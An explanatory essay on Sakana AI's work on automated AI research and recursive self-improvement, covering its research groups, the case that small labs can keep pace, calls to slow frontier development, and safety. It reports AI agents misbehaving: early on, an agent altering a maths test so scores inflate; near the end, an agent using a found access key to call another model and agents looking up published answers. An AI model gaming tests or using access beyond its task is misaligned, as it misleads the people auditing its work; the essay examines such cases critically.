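Another project shows why people still had to check the work. The task was to improve how a language model trains on mathematics problems. In two of three runs with one combination of model and software, the agent also changed the test. It let the model answer each question several times and took the most common answer, which inflated the score without improving the training. The instructions hadn't forbidden this and the rubrics didn't cover it, so it passed the automatic checks. The researchers discovered it only by reading the code themselves. An agent based on another model made the opposite mistake,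 following its instructions so strictly that it never tuned any settings after changing the algorithm.

Lange and colleagues conclude that specifying tasks precisely and auditing the results are becoming central research skills. This is Sakana's most practical account of a meta-scientist's job, though it sounds more modest than providing vision. They see autonomous runs as a cheap way to screen many directions, with people turning the most promising into verified results. They acknowledge that none of their evaluations measures whether an idea is new, a weakness the first version shared.

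### The Frontier Intelligence Group

Sakana still pays people to come up with speculative ideas. In September 2026 Sakana AI (2026) announced its Frontier Intelligence Group, which had already been growing inside the company. The group's members get time for long-term ideas, freedom to fail, and relief from pressure to raise benchmark scores. The company encourages them to do research that wouldn't happen without them. One project trains networks of up to 1,000 layers without backpropagation. The experiment that replaced Picbreeder's visitors with AI agents also came from members of the group.

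The announcement presents self-improving AI as a natural route to the next breakthrough, but only one of several. If Sakana thought its systems could already do this kind of research, it would have less reason to protect people's time for it. The group is therefore decent evidence of what the company thinks AI can't do yet, although offering research freedom also helps with recruiting. It isn't evidence that people will always do this research. At the symposium a month later, Lange used the group as a model for future AI scientists and asked how to build them in the same spirit.

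### Mathematics and physics

Schmidhuber answered the same question on stage after Ha, but divided the work by subject instead of seniority. He said that among artificial scientists, it is the mathematicians that have improved dramatically. Mathematics is deductive and its rules are given as axioms, so a machine can search for a proof or a disproof entirely on a computer. A physicist has to work out the rules from raw observations, which is much harder. Schmidhuber expects a machine to discover a new physical law for the first time at roughly the same time as one first composes a melody that ranks with the hundred best in history.

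This contrast is worth taking seriously partly because mathematics is easier to check. A program can verify a formal proof line by line, whereas an experiment can go wrong in ways that nobody thought to forbid, as the altered mathematics test did. The contrast isn't absolute, since physicists also make deductions and axioms don't tell a mathematician which theorems are worth proving.

Machine learning, the source of most of Sakana's evidence, falls between the two. Researchers have to discover what works by experiment, but the experiments run on a computer and are relatively quick and easy to repeat. Success there is therefore weak evidence of what AI can do in physics or biology. In a small step toward physical experiments, Stefania Druga of Sakana AI connected a microscope and sensors to the Agentic Scientist. The system predicted the best lighting for collecting data and then adjusted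 the lights itself.

### Objections

Carl Bergstrom, a biologist, and Jevin West, an information scientist, both at the University of Washington, worry that machine-written papers may overwhelm peer review. At the 2024 price, a thousand papers would cost about $15,000 to produce, but reviewing them would take 9,000 hours if each had three reviewers who spent three hours on it. Sakana AI raised the same concern when it announced the first system, and called for labels on papers and reviews written largely by AI.

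Making someone responsible for every claim in a paper, as the researchers did with the ALIFE paper, is a better response to a flood of submissions than automating review. The reviewer that Lu and colleagues built is too lenient to keep weak papers out, and authors could learn to write for it. Anyone who really checks each result and citation can't submit a thousand papers, but conferences would have to enforce such a rule because the people most likely to flood them are the least likely to follow it voluntarily.

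Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, objects that automation may take the training and satisfaction out of science. Many people become researchers because they enjoy finding things out, and they may enjoy writing specifications for agents less. The best reply is that science is mainly for the benefit of people who aren't researchers. Sakana AI has suggested that systems like The AI Scientist could help cure all diseases if people develop them safely, and patients have little reason to care whether anyone enjoyed discovering the cure. People could still do research by hand for pleasure, as they still play chess.

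That reply is strong for medicine but much weaker for a minor machine-learning paper, where the main benefit may be what the researcher learned. The comparison with chess is also limited, because universities and companies pay most scientists for results and may stop paying for results that come more slowly.

The loss of training is a particular problem for Ha, who wants interns to think like professors. Today's professors learned to think that way partly by spending years on work that agents now take over, including working out why experiments failed. Much of that experience never appears in papers, so students can't get it by reading. In that remark, Ha describes the people Sakana wants to hire but doesn't explain how they would learn to think like professors.

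Agents might help students develop judgement, because a student who can run twenty small projects in a year sees many more hypotheses fail than one who spends the year on a single project. Auditing can also teach judgement, since catching the altered mathematics test required understanding what the score was supposed to measure. But a student already needs some of that understanding to notice a problem. Universities may therefore have to keep teaching people to do by hand what agents do faster, much as schools still teach arithmetic. Companies have little incentive to pay for this training, because each can hire people who trained elsewhere.

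## What automated research means for the pace of AI progress

If AI takes over much of the work of AI research, AI may improve faster. Sakana AI is betting on this. It is also betting that faster research will let a laboratory with modest computing power keep up with the largest ones.

### The RSI Lab

In June 2026 Sakana AI opened its RSI Lab, a research group tasked with using AI to redesign how AI is developed. The announcement has no named author, but the company tells applicants in a job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, RSI Lab*, that they will work directly with Ha.

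Sakana AI described a plan in four phases:

1. The company builds models designed for agents from the start, instead of adapting chatbots, along with simulated worlds.
2. The AI Scientist uses these models to do research.
3. Agents write, test and verify the code of the models they run on, so that each model helps build a better one.
4. Countries and institutions that can't afford the largest data centres build the AI systems they need.

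The third phase is full recursive self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine did not reach it because it rewrote only the code around a fixed model.

The fourth phase assumes that self-improvement is possible on what Sakana calls "modest, sample-efficient compute", meaning the system needs few attempts to find a better solution. Sakana argues that Japan has strong scientists but far less computing power than the American giants, so it has to find methods that need less, which would also suit other countries. The company wants self-improvement to become a public good instead of a prize for one winner. These are reasons for a Japanese laboratory to look for such methods, but they don't show that it is likely to find them.

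### Ha's plan for a loop

At the October 2026 symposium, Ha said Sakana plans to pre-train a language model and a world model, the kind of learned simulation that he and Schmidhuber described in 2018. (Pre-training is the first and usually the most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.) The two models will work together on difficult tasks, and The AI Scientist will improve both in a loop. Ha said this doesn't look very different from Schmidhuber's older design, in which a controller uses a world model to help choose actions.

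The loop doesn't exist yet. Takuya Akiba, who leads the language-model team, said pre-training of the first small model, provisionally called Sawara Small, would start in December 2026. If all goes well, the company will release it in spring 2027.

In the same talk Ha repeated a remark he often makes on social media, that foundation models are among the "fastest-depreciating financial assets" in history. He called this a real struggle for someone whose company makes them. Fast depreciation helps a small company because a rival's expensive model soon loses its lead. But it also favours rich companies, which can keep paying for new models, and Sakana's own models will lose value just as quickly. The loop is a sensible response, since a good method for making models could stay valuable after any single model becomes obsolete.

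### Can a small laboratory keep up?

Neither Ha nor his colleagues have set out the case for small laboratories as a formal argument, but their statements add up to one:

1. Progress is the product of computing power and research efficiency.
2. Automated research raises research efficiency.
3. So a small laboratory can make up in efficiency what it lacks in computing power.

The first premise comes from Akiba, who said in a symposium talk transcribed by Sakana AI that computing power determines how many experiments a laboratory can run, while research efficiency is how much it learns from each one. He considers the two equally important and has seen huge differences in efficiency between researchers. He also cited an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that final training runs took only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development. Much of the rest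 went on trial and error.

That estimate supports Akiba's point that building language models is largely a research competition, but it also implies a limit for small laboratories. A laboratory with a tenth of OpenAI's computing power could do the final training run and nothing else. One with a hundredth couldn't do the final run, however well it chose its experiments, unless its research cut the computing power needed for training by more than a factor of ten.

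The second premise is true only for some kinds of automation. An agent that writes code quickly saves staff time, but the laboratory learns no more from each experiment. Research efficiency rises if agents choose better experiments or learn more from the results. Akiba named both talent density and "AI tokens at scale" as drivers of a team's research capability. Language models need computing power to process tokens, which are units of text, so a richer laboratory can buy some research efficiency as well.

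The conclusion also assumes that the small laboratory's efficiency increases more than its rivals' does. To see how much this matters, suppose a large laboratory has 100 units of computing power and a small one has 5. Both start with a research efficiency of 1, which automation normally multiplies by four.

| Hypothetical case | Large laboratory | Small laboratory | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither automates | 100 × 1 = 100 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 20 to 1 |
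| Only the small one automates | 100 × 1 = 100 | 5 × 4 = 20 | 5 to 1 |
| Both automate | 100 × 4 = 400 | 5 × 4 = 20 | 20 to 1 |
| Both automate, but the large one has better models | 100 × 8 = 800 | 5 × 4 = 20 | 40 to 1 |

If only the small laboratory automates, it closes much of the gap, but it would need a twentyfold gain to catch up. If both automate, the ratio between them returns to its original value, the absolute gap grows from 95 to 380, and the small laboratory would need an eightyfold gain to catch up.

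The formula leaves out two things that help small laboratories. Research may have diminishing returns, so that twenty times as much of it produces only a somewhat better model. Ideas and models also spread. Akiba said that recent open models, which anyone can download and adapt, are close to the best closed ones and good enough for real work. A small laboratory can start from these instead of rediscovering everything. It might then stay six months behind and still serve its customers well, although six months will mean a bigger gap in capability if the leaders speed up.

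### What Sakana has done with little computing power

Sakana's main example is ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from 2025 in which language models rewrite programs as part of an evolutionary search. It adjusts which programs it builds on and filters out proposals that aren't new, so it wastes fewer tests. The company says ShinkaEvolve solved complex optimisation problems using only 150 candidate programs.

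This is good evidence that a clever search can reduce the number of attempts needed, but the time each attempt takes matters too. Running 150 tests takes two and a half hours if each lasts a minute, but almost three years on the same machines if each requires training a language model for a week. Researchers get around this by testing ideas on small models, at the risk that the results won't hold for large ones.

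ShinkaEvolve also found a new formula that could be used to train language models made up of many specialised sub-networks. These models send each piece of text to only a few sub-networks, and the formula spreads the work so that some aren't overloaded while others sit idle. Of the company's examples, this comes closest to self-improvement, but someone would still have to train a model with the formula and show that the new model makes better discoveries.

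Another example is ALE-Agent, which designs algorithms for hard optimisation problems. Sakana AI reports that the agent used only $1,300 of computing to win a programming contest with 804 participants. The RSI Lab announcement gives conflicting explanations for the win. It first credits "massive inference-time scaling", which means using a lot of computing power while working on a problem, but later claims the agent won by learning from its failures and not by using more computing.

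Namazu Small, a language model that Sakana released in November 2026, may be the best recent evidence for doing more with fewer resources. Sakana took the pre-trained base of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and trained it further. On average across 25 benchmarks, Namazu Small beat Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which is about four times as large. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, it scored 73.5, compared with 36.1 for Nemotron 3 Super. But on SimpleQA Verified, which tests factual knowledge, it scored 6.8, compared with 18.1 for Nemotron 3 Super and 9.1 for the Nvidia model of the same size as Namazu Small.

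A small company can evidently train a model to beat a much larger one at the skills it chooses. But Sakana didn't attribute this result to automated research, and Nvidia had already paid for most of the pre-training.

### What the large laboratories have done

The large laboratories are automating research too. WinBuzzer's *Sakana AI Opens Lab For Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025 that designs algorithms. One of its discoveries improved how Google's data centres schedule work and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. A saving like that is worth far more to Google than to a company with few machines. heise online's *AIs that program themselves* says that many AI companies are already experimenting with self-improvement, and that it is doubtful whether self-improvement will offset the advantage of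 huge data centres.

It is less clear how much automation has sped up AI research so far. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

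Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview the following month. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true, because AI may be doing a growing share of the work while the remaining problems get harder, which would leave the overall pace unchanged. The October report deserves more weight on the size of the effect because it includes measurements.

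*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) comes closer to measuring what Akiba means by research efficiency. In this test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. The model used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

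This strongly supports the second premise, at least on tasks of this kind. It supports the conclusion less strongly, because the model belongs to one of the largest AI companies. Sakana can pay to use it, as can everyone else. If efficiency keeps doubling every three months, a laboratory that uses a new model internally for three months before selling it will be twice as efficient as its customers during that time. The last row of the table assumes an advantage of that size.

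The autumn's mathematical results also favour the large laboratories. OpenAI's systems proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard optimisation problems, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). They also proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of outside experts accepted that proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026).

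Mathematics might have suited a small laboratory with clever methods, because a proof needs no trial training runs. Axiom Math, a smaller company, reported in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its agents had produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. That result was already known, however, whereas OpenAI's proofs were new. None of this directly measures the pace of AI research, which depends on experiments.

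### Borrowed models

Sakana's dependence on other companies' models is another problem for the argument. *Sakana Fugu* describes a language model trained to delegate work to other models and combine their answers. Fugu can improve as those models improve, so it benefits from the large laboratories' spending without having to match it. Akiba said his team already uses AI to develop AI, but "it's probably not our own models".

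He hopes Sawara will take over some of that work and help develop its own successor. He calls this "fractional RSI", which is a fair name because people and outside models would still do the rest. Until then, Sakana relies on the large laboratories for much of the research efficiency that is supposed to let it compete with them, and they could raise prices or withhold their best models.

Open models would reduce this risk, but they are closer to the frontier in some fields than in others. On JFinBench, Sakana's benchmark of Japanese financial examinations, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 95.8 and the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 83.4. When the models could search the web and use other tools, the gap between the best closed and best open models shrank from 12.4 points to 4.4.

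The evidence supports a more modest claim than the RSI Lab's, which is that a small laboratory can build excellent specialised systems by using other people's models well. The Decoder's *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself can break the compute arms race* calls the larger idea plausible but notes that nobody has yet proved that self-improving systems can offset the advantage of large data centres.

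### Warnings and calls to slow down

The Decoder also contrasts Sakana's emphasis on the benefits of self-improvement with Anthropic's position. Anthropic sees the benefits too, but warns that fully self-improving AI systems could drive their own development faster than institutions can keep up. It has suggested that a global pause in frontier AI development would be an option worth considering in that case.

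Others called for limits in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed that call.

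In November Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would require outside testing, let governments block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. That wait would directly slow the kind of loop Ha has described. But Amodei opposes a general pause and aimed the proposal at frontier laboratories, so it might not cover a company of Sakana's size.

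If self-improvement works on modest computing power, as the small-laboratory argument holds, slowing a few large companies would achieve little. Many others could carry on, and governments would find them harder to monitor than a handful of huge data centres. Spreading the technology widely, as Sakana hopes to do, would then worsen the problem that worries Anthropic. If the argument is wrong, rules for the largest laboratories would cover most of the danger, but Sakana would have much less to offer the countries it wants to help.

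### What Sakana says about safety

In the RSI Lab announcement, Sakana says it has seen self-modifications that passed benchmarks but failed in use, and agents that found shortcuts around their constraints. It promises to publish negative results and to build checks into its self-improvement loops from the start. It also says that responsible self-improvement makes capability sustainable rather than limiting it.

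That is convincing for reward hacking, since a false gain is useless to the company as well as potentially dangerous. The AI CUDA Engineer's false speed-ups, for example, embarrassed Sakana. It is less convincing for a system that works as intended but changes faster than people can review it, because keeping that system safe would mean slowing it down for careful review.

JFinBench provides a recent example of an agent finding an unexpected shortcut. In an early trial, a question on inheritance tax referred to diagrams that were missing from the agents' working environment. The environment also contained an access key for a service that runs many companies' models. An agent using Gemini 3.8 Flash found the key, sent the question to another model, and made 59 calls for help in all. The researchers hadn't forbidden this, but the agent's answer no longer measured its own ability.

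For the final evaluation, they supplied the diagrams, banned the use of published answers and audited every log. Agents still looked up answers in 8 of 11,556 attempts, or about one in 1,400. An automated laboratory could routinely run that many experiments, and a single false result could cause errors in the work that builds on it.

In November 2026 Sakana announced a Security Research Group, which Ha leads with Akihiro Umegai. It studies how AI agents at different organisations could defend against cyberattacks together, and how to keep AI systems secure and safe. The group treats agents that find ways around their constraints as a central technical problem. It wants to limit each agent's authority to its task, trace why an agent acted, and check automated repairs against criteria that the automation can't rewrite.

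In his statement for the launch, Ha said that AI is already changing what attackers and defenders can do in cybersecurity, and that defenders need tools that "improve as fast as the threats do". He described security as an adversarial environment that never stops changing, which makes it a natural subject for the company's work on evolution and groups of agents.

An earlier project partly supports him. In Digital Red Queen, language models wrote programs that fought their predecessors in the programming game Core War, and the programs tended to get better against human-written opponents they had never faced. Real networks are much messier than a game, and the group asks how to apply the method to them safely. Ha's statement also doesn't address Anthropic's concern, because a company could defend its systems perfectly against attackers and still develop AI faster than institutions can handle.

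Ha's colleague Robert Lange made the clearest statement from Sakana on halting progress at the October symposium. He called safety really important but said the solution is to use AI to develop AI safely, not to stop AI progress. He suggested applying AI scientists to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and to monitoring the reasoning that models write down before they answer.

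Such work could help a great deal, and automation makes more of it affordable. But Lange's proposal relies on safety research keeping pace with capability research, which often has the advantage of clear scores to optimise. A measure of safety that is easy to cheat would give false reassurance. Using AI for safety research is also compatible with a pause, which would give that research time to catch up.

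Ha may not share Lange's view. He did not discuss pauses, timelines for advanced AI or the risk of human extinction in the published transcript of the symposium or in his statement on the Security Research Group, so neither source shows what he thinks about them.
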